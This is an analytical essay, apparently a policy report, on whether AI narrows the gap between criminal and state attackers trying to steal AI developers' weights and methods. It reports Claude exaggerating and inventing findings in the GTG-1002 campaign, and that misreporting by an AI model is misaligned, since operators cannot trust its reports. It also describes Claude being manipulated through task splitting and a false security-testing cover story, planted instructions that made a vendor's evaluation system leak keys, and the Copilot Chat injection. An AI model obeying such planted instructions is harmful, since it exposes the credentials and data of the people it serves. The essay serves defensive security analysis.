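AI's effect on interception is less clear. Renting a model doesn't give an attacker access to internet cables. Thiergart's group is unsure whether a developer could protect long-distance links between its data centres from a state, even with several layers of encryption. Still, an attacker can sometimes get the same information by hacking a company that carries it. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. The group got in with stolen administrator credentials, which criminals often steal too.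 AI therefore gives ordinary attackers a partial substitute for interception where the company carrying the traffic has weak defences, but not where the traffic crosses a well-guarded network.

Supply chains divide in a similar way. AI has made attacks through software suppliers easier, as the ShinyHunters affiliate's supply-chain attack suggests, but it helps less with hardware. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption of the devices it sold to other governments. A crime group could not use a commercial model to buy a manufacturer and run it convincingly for that long. A model might help the group design a malicious component, but someone would still have to get it into the developer's servers.

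Criminals without state backing can also get physical access to data centres. RAND mentions robbers who overpowered a guard at a data facility in Chicago and took servers worth thousands of dollars. But unlike robbers who want to sell the equipment, someone stealing weights would rather the owner didn't notice, and may also have to open hardware designed to resist tampering. RAND thinks probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill to do this.

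The same limit applies to networks with no outside connection. The security company ESET identified 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, and suspected that state actors were behind all of them. AI could probably help an ordinary attacker write this kind of malware, but someone would still have to carry the USB device into the building.

AI does not change the legal powers of states. Governments can search a traveller's laptop at an airport, detain an employee or require a supplier to give them access. An order in June 2026 showed how much a government can demand of an AI developer. The US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for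 everyone. The order was regulation by Anthropic's own government and did not involve theft. A hostile government has no such authority over Anthropic, but it may have authority over a factory that supplies the company or over the parents of one of its engineers.

States can also wait. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly required its makers to attack five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. Waiting can work even against isolated networks, because an attacker who already has malware inside needs only one unintended communication with the outside. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind had about 300 such communications each year.

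AI agents make waiting easier, since they can check a target every hour for years. But a crime group still has to pay its members in the meantime, and they risk arrest each year. Activists and people with grudges don't need a profit. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report, for example, had a political aim. Of all ordinary attackers, they perhaps come closest to matching a state's patience, though they lack the protection a state gives its hackers.

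AI helps ordinary attackers most in matching state advantages that consist of knowledge or labour. It helps much less where someone has to be present in a building, and not at all where the advantage comes from a government's authority.

### State attackers use AI as well

States can buy the same AI tools as criminals, and they have more skilled people to direct them. The best-known example is GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and published its findings that November.

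Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

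A person chose the target and started the framework. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. After a person approved the next stage, Claude broke in, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People also decided whether Claude could enter especially sensitive systems and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

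That percentage leaves out much of what made the campaign possible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. Claude also had to wait for human review between stages. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

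Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs anyone could download.

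Outside experts disagreed about how significant this was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all familiar and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in.

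Outsiders also can't be certain of the link to China. Klein pointed to similarities with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who worked nine to six and took weekends off. He said there was further evidence he could not share. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built their own, and wondered in CyberScoop whether they had wanted to be noticed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

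These doubts mostly concern the size of the uplift and who received it. They give little reason to think that the campaign didn't happen. Later evidence has also weakened some of the scepticism. Independent researchers said in 2025 that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, but the agents that Snorre Fagerland watched in October 2026 needed very little human input.

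Whether a case like GTG-1002 helps states stay ahead depends on whether AI adds a fixed amount of labour to an operation or multiplies the labour it already has. If AI adds the work of ten people, a lone criminal has the workforce of an OC3 group, while a state's OC4 operation grows only from a hundred people to a hundred and ten. If AI lets each skilled operator do the work of ten, the state's hundred operators do the work of a thousand. The ratio between the state's labour and the criminal's stays the same, but the absolute difference is ten times larger.

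GTG-1002 fits the multiplying version better, because skilled people had to build the framework and check the results. That requirement has since weakened, and any lead the Chinese group gained by building its own framework lasted less than a year. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software now reproduces much of the framework.

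GTG-20006, the group behind the hotel WiFi attacks, shows what a state attacker could do with AI by 2026. Anthropic's findings fit public reports that link the group to Russian state hackers whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. The operators then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

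The group's most important use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Agents tested the malware against security products, and when a product detected it, they changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer did. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the spies to spend time and money replacing them. If AI can replace the tools automatically, spies avoid much of that time and expense. Anthropic says attackers can now do this faster than defenders can respond "at least in theory", so it's not clear how often they manage it in practice.

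Most of the methods Anthropic describes did not require a government. The Russian group relied on phishing, stolen credentials and malware that AI maintained, all of which are available to criminals. Its state connection shows more in how it used its access. It combined hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and it spent days working to understand a single product. A crime group would probably have tried to sell the data or demand a ransom. An AI developer's algorithmic secrets would suit the Russian group's approach much better than a crime group's, because they are worth little to someone who doesn't take the time to understand them.

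A CSIS commentary is more restrained about what states have gained, arguing that AI has only refined capabilities Russia and China already had. The Russian group Fancy Bear built malware that used an AI model to help gather information, but the security company CrowdStrike found that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. GTG-20006, a Russian group that Anthropic reported on after the commentary came out, also mostly fits this description. Spies were rebuilding malware to avoid detection long before AI, and GTG-20006 now uses AI to do it faster.

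The CSIS commentary poses a problem for the argument that AI strengthens states too. CSIS says that mid-level attackers gain most, because they know enough to check and use what a model produces but used to lack the people to work at scale. Its examples are Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations, and North Korea. CSIS also says that the gap between these attackers and the most capable ones is narrowing. Novices gain less because they often fail to recognise a model's mistakes. The commentary is short and relies heavily on security companies' findings, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

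### Matching a state and being good enough

Even if states keep all these advantages, an AI developer may not be safe from criminals. Attackers who are less capable than states can still steal from a developer if they can get past its defences.

The gap between state and criminal attackers is a poor guide to a developer's safety. Suppose a developer can stop anyone up to OC3. AI then raises a crime group from OC3 to halfway between OC3 and OC4, and a state group from OC4 to OC5. RAND's scale has no half levels, so the halfway point is only illustrative. The state's lead has grown from one level to one and a half, but the crime group can now get in.

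The leading developers may be close to this situation. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah, though Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is right, an attacker slightly better than a strong crime group might succeed against these companies, yet could still fall far short of a top-priority operation by a major intelligence service. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code repository without planting an employee, tampering with a server or intercepting calls.

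An attacker also needs only one way in. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, and that a forgotten copy of the weights can undo an otherwise excellent security system. If such a copy sits on a poorly guarded server, a state gains nothing extra from being able to bug the building, because a criminal who finds the server gets the same file.

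Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit but does not yet give attackers access to organisations that have their basic security in order. This fairly describes most of the cases so far. But a large company has to get the basics right for every employee and supplier, and Hacktron's route into OpenAI began at a supplier.

The advantages that AI doesn't supply matter more as defences improve. At SL5, the weights sit on an isolated network, so a remote attacker has nothing to connect to, however good their model. They would have to get a person, a device or a tampered component inside, which states are good at and AI barely helps with. People who expect states to keep their advantage are therefore probably right about a developer with SL5 defences, but their case is much weaker for one at SL3, where an attacker may not need a state's advantages at all.

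States may also remain better at getting the secrets out. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that attacks by then-current AI models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Being easy to detect is a serious problem for an attacker who needs days to copy the weights, but much less of a problem for one stealing a short description of a training method. Ordinary attackers will therefore probably be able to steal algorithmic insights well before they can steal the best-guarded weights, and they could do both without ever matching a state.

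## The view that the easy routes need no elite attacker

Anthropic claims that AI has closed the gap, and others reply that states keep their advantage. A third view is that an attacker's capability matters less than either side assumes, because many of a developer's secrets are held outside its best-guarded systems, by employees, contractors, suppliers and account holders. Someone who already has a login, or can get one from a careless colleague, doesn't need a stock of zero-days or an intelligence service.

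The argument is largely that the more people have some access, the more there are who might steal, be tricked or make a mistake. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and watch them closely. It can't restrict its methods in the same way, because engineers have to read, discuss and change them every day, and it can't restrict the use of its models that way either, because it sells that use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people rate and test a model's answers, between May 2025 and April 2026. If one in ten thousand of them were willing to steal, that would be five people who could start without breaking in.

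Mistakes add up in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from RAND's 2024 report, that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contained an unprotected password or similar secret. At that rate, 55 of every 10,000 changes would contain one. Frontier developers are presumably more careful than the average GitHub user, but an attacker may need only one working password.

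If this view is right, a developer could lose its methods to one of its own engineers even if AI did nothing to narrow the gap between criminals and states. Checking what contractors can access would also often be a better use of a developer's security budget than adding another layer of protection against zero-days.

### How experts rated the routes

The fullest evidence for the view comes from RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight people at greater length. Before the workshop, participants judged which methods each class of attacker could use to steal an insight and how well particular defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find security levels that were too weak or too strong, adjusted those levels, and asked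 for comments on the draft.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation), shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. All but the poisoning are ways of seeing, hearing or remembering something, which is enough to steal a training method that fits on a page.

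Participants rated human and procedural routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. Even an OC1 attacker could use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, tampered open-source software or social engineering (tricking staff into helping). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these routes succeed mainly because of the defender's failures and require little technical skill. Participants worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, including employees who reveal something by accident in a conference talk or over dinner.

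The ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem. The experts answered yes or no for each route, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows that many of the experts thought a route was feasible, not that it usually works. The group was also small, with three specialists in human intelligence but only one in AI research, who might have known better than the others what an outsider could learn from an overheard conversation.

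Each vector is also a single technique, and a real theft usually needs several. An exposed password is easy to find, but it may not give access to anything valuable. Among the human routes, a hobbyist can chat to a researcher at a conference but will struggle to blackmail one or plant a spy. RAND's finding covers enough routes to worry a developer, but it doesn't show that a hobbyist is as dangerous as an intelligence service.

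The workshop's date supports this view, though, because the experts gave their ratings in May 2025, before most of the AI-driven campaigns that Anthropic, Amazon and Google later described. The experts already thought amateurs could use these routes, so the agents that came later can't have made the routes easy.

### Limiting what each person knows

RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting people see only the ones they need. Some of the most important ideas in AI can be explained so briefly that locking up a few files can't protect them. Workshop participants said the attention mechanism behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A developer can't stop its researchers talking, so it has to limit how much each of them knows.

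The study's rules for separating research get stricter at each security level. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive research to people who need it. At level 3, each compartment has a list of authorised people, a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's login system enforces the boundaries. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a spy who gets a job at the company should reach only one area of research. At level 5, nobody in a top compartment may work in another, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels.

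Compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. The experts largely agreed that developers needed compartments, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to research. Some cybersecurity specialists also doubted the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, while most people with an intelligence background thought them essential against states.

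A developer's own AI tools can undermine the compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might suggest a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private repositories by planting instructions for it. RAND's level 4 bans coding assistants that run outside the developer's own systems. Anthropic could comply by running Claude internally, but Claude would still have to read a great deal of the code, since The Next Web reports that it now writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products.

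### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service between May 2022 and May 2023, as summarised in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In a later indictment, they put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

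While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese technology company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said its documents contained plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

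By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. Five hundred files in a year is about ten a week, which may not look unusual for an engineer whose job involves reading technical documents. The authorities arrested him on 6 March 2024 (Law360, *USA v. Ding*), about 22 months after he began.

In January 2026, a jury took three hours to find him guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August and let the theft convictions stand.

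On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

The Ding case is relevant to ordinary attackers because, on the evidence that survived, Ding was an employee who stole for his own business. If he had worked for Chinese intelligence, the case would mostly be evidence about states. But Judge Chhabria, who acquitted him of economic espionage, wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order, Chhabria had found "overwhelming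 evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

Still, a thief acting for himself can be hard to tell from one acting for a state. Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and the US Department of Justice quoted his application as promising to help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure. Timing was part of the judge's difficulty, and Courthouse News reported that he called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already intended to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files in spring 2023. A thief can take secrets for himself and seek a government's support later, so a state could gain from a theft it had no part in.

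Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of espionage. Ding may have been inept in some ways, but he was able to copy the files. He had no team, and he needed no exploit because Google had given him access to the documents. AI apparently didn't help him either, since his uploads began about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

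RAND's level 3 includes several measures against this kind of theft, such as software that detects sensitive files leaving the company and monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff. Limiting employees to the files their jobs require might also have helped. The stolen files covered chips, networking and the software that coordinates them, and if Ding's job needed only one of these, he should not have had access to the others.

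Much of what he took was about computing infrastructure, so it is a borderline case under RAND's definition of algorithmic insights. His oldest files were 19 months old by the time he downloaded them. Some insights keep their value for years, but others lose it within weeks because someone else discovers the same thing. Copying slowly is safer for a thief, but some of the material goes out of date before he finishes.

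### Contractors with a key

In the spring of 2026, a few contractors gained access to Mythos Preview, one of the most closely restricted AI models in the world. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and correct a model's answers. The Next Web, drawing on a report Anthropic published in August, says the contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models unrelated to their assigned work.

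The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this only through an outside tip. It then cut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

Anthropic says nobody took weights or customer data, or got into its core networks. The company was assessing its own incident, but it published that assessment alongside some embarrassing admissions. One was that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to the vendors. Another was that a setting had switched off the biological filters on the feedback platforms for 11 months. It had also switched off the records of what the filters would have caught, so nobody could find the problem without going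 back to the raw conversations. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

Two weeks of access can have lasting value, because a thief who uses a model to find zero-days keeps them after the company cancels the key, and could also save the model's answers to train another model. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that the contractors did either, but they did reach a restricted model without approval. The account does not mention any use of AI in finding the flaw. Their main advantage was that they already worked on the platforms.

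The press also reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a vendor's system. According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond that system. This may be an outside account of the same incident, so it is safer not to count it separately.

### A criminal who wanted an unreleased model

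The attacker that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 did not start from such a position. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used to steal from hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one case, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. The criminal then turned to the AI industry.

The criminal's first successful attack was on an AI vendor, one of the smaller companies that build on or test other companies' models. The criminal planted instructions that caused the vendor's automated system for evaluating AI to reveal the passwords and keys it held, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used these keys for further attacks, with the vendor paying for the AI.

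The criminal then tried much the same approach on about thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each. AI agents did much of the work. They examined targets and tried to break in, several at a time, and checked which findings gave real access. In another setup, agents tested web applications without supervision. Anthropic's figure of about thirty includes every company attacked, whether or not the criminal got in.

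The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that all of them failed and that its own systems were never compromised.

The contractors and this criminal wanted similar access, but only the contractors' simpler attempt succeeded. A few of them, employed by a supplier, reached Mythos Preview through one flaw. The criminal was experienced and had a set of AI agents and other people's keys, but didn't reach any unreleased model. The comparison isn't exact, since the two may have wanted different models and faced different defences, but it suggests that a position inside the supply chain helped more than the AI tools did.

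Most stolen keys don't threaten a developer's secrets, because they only open models that the thief could have bought access to. Criminals want the keys to sell or, like the French-speaking hacktivist, to hide behind. Anthropic describes one group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers. An operator affiliated with ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that the apps' makers had left inside.

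A few keys are more valuable because they give access to restricted models. Anthropic says some groups try to reach these models through vendors, evaluators and the organisations in its trusted access programmes. The programme for Mythos had roughly quadrupled in size by June 2026, so mistakes at many more outside companies could expose the model. Anthropic can cancel these companies' access, but it can't run their security.

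### Access without rank

None of these attackers obtained weights. Ding got documents, the contractors got temporary use of a model, and GTG-50020 got keys belonging to Anthropic's customers. This is partly because developers can isolate weights from most of the easy routes but can't do the same with their methods. The view is therefore strong for algorithmic insights and short-term use of a model, but these cases give it little support on weights.

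The claim that such thefts need no elite attacker also depends on what counts as elite. As an insider, Ding counts as OC3 on RAND's scale. When Google hired him, it gave him access that an outside criminal might have spent months trying to get. Thefts like his show how easily someone can reach OC3 on access, the dimension that matters most, but they don't show that the scale is wrong. A developer with thousands of staff and contractors has many people who are already partway to OC3.

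The known cases may also understate the problem. Uploads and API keys leave records, which is how prosecutors could count Ding's files. A researcher who explains a training method to a friend at another company leaves no record, and may not realise that the method was secret. RAND's experts feared this kind of leak most, but it is the least likely to appear in a court case or an incident report, so their concern is hard to confirm or dismiss.

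AI apparently did not help Ding, and there is no sign that it helped the contractors get their key. It did speed up GTG-50020's attacks, since one criminal could hardly have attacked thirty companies in four days by hand. The AI system on the victim's side may have been just as important. The criminal tricked the vendor's evaluation system, which held valuable keys, into following planted instructions. As developers and suppliers give more passwords to AI agents, they give attackers more targets to trick, even if the attackers become no more skilled.

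Developers can close many of the easy routes without the security of an intelligence agency. RAND thinks the measures in its first two security levels for protecting insights are inexpensive, and that many AI companies probably have most of them already. Once these routes are closed, attackers need more skill or patience, so a state's advantages start to matter again.

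## How much AI adds to an attacker's ability

Once a developer has closed the easy routes, an attacker needs skill to get in, so the dispute is over how much of that skill AI supplies. Real incidents are poor evidence because investigators rarely see the same attackers working without AI. Researchers have instead run two kinds of test. In one, an AI model attacks a simulated network without human help, which shows what the model can do alone. In the other, researchers give AI to some people and not to others, then compare how the two groups do. Only the second kind measures uplift, which is how much AI adds to a person's ability.

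### AI attacking alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. The attacking agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in nine stages, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

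Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, or half the route. Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model, was the first to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

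With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the jump from three to six might be partly luck. The change from no completions by any model to several by two developers' models is much less likely to be luck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. AISI's figures support that comparison, but a second company having an equally capable model is little reason to worry less.

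The newer Mythos Preview also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial part.

All these results depend on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, and models were still making progress when they reached it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in tokens produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker who could pay for more tokens than AISI did could therefore get further with the same model.

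To track the pace of change, AISI uses shorter tasks and measures how long a task can be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, but AISI can't tell whether they are exceptions because its tasks are becoming too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

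### A harder network

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it separates the research systems from the office and management systems. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems. This target is more relevant to AI developers than The Last Ones.

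The builders followed many recommended security practices, such as encrypting or signing internal traffic, giving administrators a dedicated workstation and installing software that monitors each machine for signs of attack. They also left out the deliberately vulnerable path that AISI had put into its earlier ranges.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

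| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every run |
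| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

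GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, where good security practice stopped it. The same practice did not change the outcome for the newer Astra models, though it may have slowed them down.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent that can invent and test new plans would have given the low-skilled attackers in Amazon's case the ability they lacked.

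Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Zero Energy goes further and suggests that the best models can also add depth, at least in a laboratory and without their safeguards.

### What the ranges leave out

Nobody monitors the network in The Last Ones, it has no defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

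Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no security staff. No person or AI system responded to attacks, so an agent could work there for 15 hours without anyone investigating. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that they don't show a model could evade a capable security team.

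The ranges also provide little evidence about how well AI can break in from outside. In The Last Ones, the agent starts after somebody has gained access. AISI intended Zero Energy's agents to start further out, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems from the beginning, though without any login. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test both starting points. Many real attackers already have ways to get in, such as the stolen passwords and careless suppliers that gave the criminals in Anthropic's cases their first access.

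Some of the simplifications may have made the agents' job harder. Zero Energy is a small network with no staff to trick, no forgotten old systems and no cloud services to misconfigure. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks, and he considers it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some live British company networks by themselves. AISI treats the results as a minimum. A better program around the model, more computing power or a skilled person directing the agent could improve on them.

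Zero Energy also ends once the agent gains administrator control of the research systems, so it doesn't test whether an agent could then copy out a developer's model weights without being noticed.

### When repeated attempts help

An agent that fails on a cyber range can start again because nobody is watching. This makes a modest success rate look more dangerous than it would be against a company with an alert security team.

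Suppose each run has a 30 per cent chance of success, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones. The chance that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent. With ten runs, it is about 97 per cent.

Now suppose that there is a security team. In each run, the attacker succeeds with a chance of 0.3, or the team detects the attacker and shuts them out for good with a chance of *d*. If neither happens, the attacker has failed unnoticed and can try again. The attacker might succeed on the first run, or fail unnoticed once and succeed on the second, and so on:

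0.3 + 0.3(0.7 − *d*) + 0.3(0.7 − *d*)² + … = 0.3 / (0.3 + *d*)

| Chance of detection in each run | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% |

Easy repetition helps an attacker only when failures go unnoticed. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, a second attempt raises the attacker's chance of success from 30 to 42 per cent, but further attempts can never raise it above 50 per cent. In the last row, the team catches every failure, so the attacker gets only one try.

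Detection most hurts attackers who rely on making many attempts. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance per attempt would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within a hundred unnoticed attempts. If each attempt also carries a 30 per cent chance of being caught and stopped, that falls to 9 per cent, however often they try. A highly skilled attacker with a 70 per cent chance per attempt would still have a 70 per cent chance, because they rarely need a second attempt. If the target monitors its alarms, a crime group therefore can't match an intelligence service just by using an agent to make many clumsy attempts.

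The calculation's assumption that detection ends an attack is too favorable to defenders. Attackers can return through another account, and a fast agent may finish before anyone reacts. A team that reads overnight alerts at 9 a.m. would have been too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, which is true on a range that the testers reset. On a real network, an attacker may keep what earlier attempts gained. RAND researchers saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress another had left on the same system. An attacker might then need far fewer attempts than calculated.

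Nobody has published a good estimate of *d* for an AI developer. The NCSC found in March that AI attacks were noisy, which suggests that *d* is high. But when AISI let agents search for flaws in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. AISI also had more advanced monitoring, which may have detected them. Still, a company can't assume that its alerting product will detect an agent.

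### People with AI

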